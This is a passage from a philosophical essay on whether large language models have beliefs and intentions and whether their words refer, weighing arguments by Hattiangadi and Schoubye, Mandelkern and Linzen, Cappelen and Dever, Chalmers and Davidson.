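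They give several reasons to think that language models lack the right attitudes. A model receives the same code for "bat" whether the text is about animals or cricket. Its training rewards only predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to go together. It also picks its words partly at random from alternatives that may differ in meaning, whereas Sita chooses among ways of expressing one belief.

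The first reason applies only to the input, since later layers give "bat" different internal states in a report of a cricket match and in a guide to caves. The second does not account for what training can produce. Training rewarded the Othello network only for predicting moves, yet the network developed states that correspond to the squares of a board and guide its output. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description, these states look like implicit beliefs about something other than tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the network has no implicit beliefs about what its tokens *mean*, which is what their argument requires. They would then need to show that training on text could not produce such beliefs either. As for randomness, the decisions of Smolin and Wilder's models were predictable even though the models also chose their words partly at random.

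*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) gives a different argument for the same conclusion. It describes two imaginary groups of speakers who live in completely different worlds and have no concepts in common, but whose words happen to be the same and to follow one another with the same frequencies. A model trained on either group's texts would learn exactly the same thing, so nothing it learned could determine which world its words were about. The argument works if word frequencies are all that matters, though it is hard to imagine two such worlds for a language as rich as English. Pictures would also distinguish the two worlds.

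Others hold that the history of a word can settle what it refers to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also get their words from people, so their words may refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When that person uses the name for the aardvark, it does not refer to the emperor.

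A model can use "Napoleon" for a user's aardvark in one conversation and for the emperor in the next, and explain the difference. Something in the model must keep track of whose use it is following. The two sides disagree about whether that amounts to an intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they have no clear argument that it does. Researchers could look for a state that distinguishes the two uses and alter it, as they altered a model's representation of the Othello board. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit attitudes, a successful alteration should count as evidence that the model has the intention.

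### Useful predictions and full beliefs

Interpretationists set a lower standard for having beliefs. On the version of their view that Smolin and Wilder discuss, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Capable models seem to meet this standard for the kinds of decision in the experiment. An interpretationist should also accept failed predictions as evidence against belief, for example if the predictions fail when the model acts over several days instead of answering a single question.

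One objection is that an observer could predict Davidson's heat-seeking missile in the same way. Interpretationists can answer that a simpler explanation of the missile predicts it just as well. A complete list of a language model's calculations would predict each word, but no person could use it, and Chalmers adds that it would not give the model's reasons. This is a good case for talking about a model's beliefs. Whether such talk is literally true depends on whether having a belief requires more than being predictable in this way, as Davidson thought it did.

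In their 2025 paper *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from observable behavior, such as answering questions and making suggestions. Answering a question, they argue, normally requires knowing something, and knowing something requires believing it. They think that rejecting this conclusion because a model is "really" doing something else, such as predicting the next word, is the same mistake as denying that people think because nerve cells only pass on signals.

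That comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks word prediction rules out belief. But it relies heavily on describing what the model does as *answering*. The airline's computer also answers a question about Flight 19, in the ordinary sense, and few people would infer that it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever can point out that a current model does much more, since it can explain its answer, defend it and apply it to a new case. Those abilities are good evidence of belief, but they are the ones Davidson asked about, so we have to examine to what extent models have them.

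If a model defends an answer in one conversation and rejects it in the next for no reason, this therefore counts against the view that models have full beliefs. The view gains support if such reversals become rare. Chalmers takes a similar view. He thinks that a model's consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests a false belief, and he suggests that a model whose answer depends on the wording of the question makes different judgements at different times. Davidson would add that a consistently wrong answer expresses a false belief only if the model can understand that it might be wrong.
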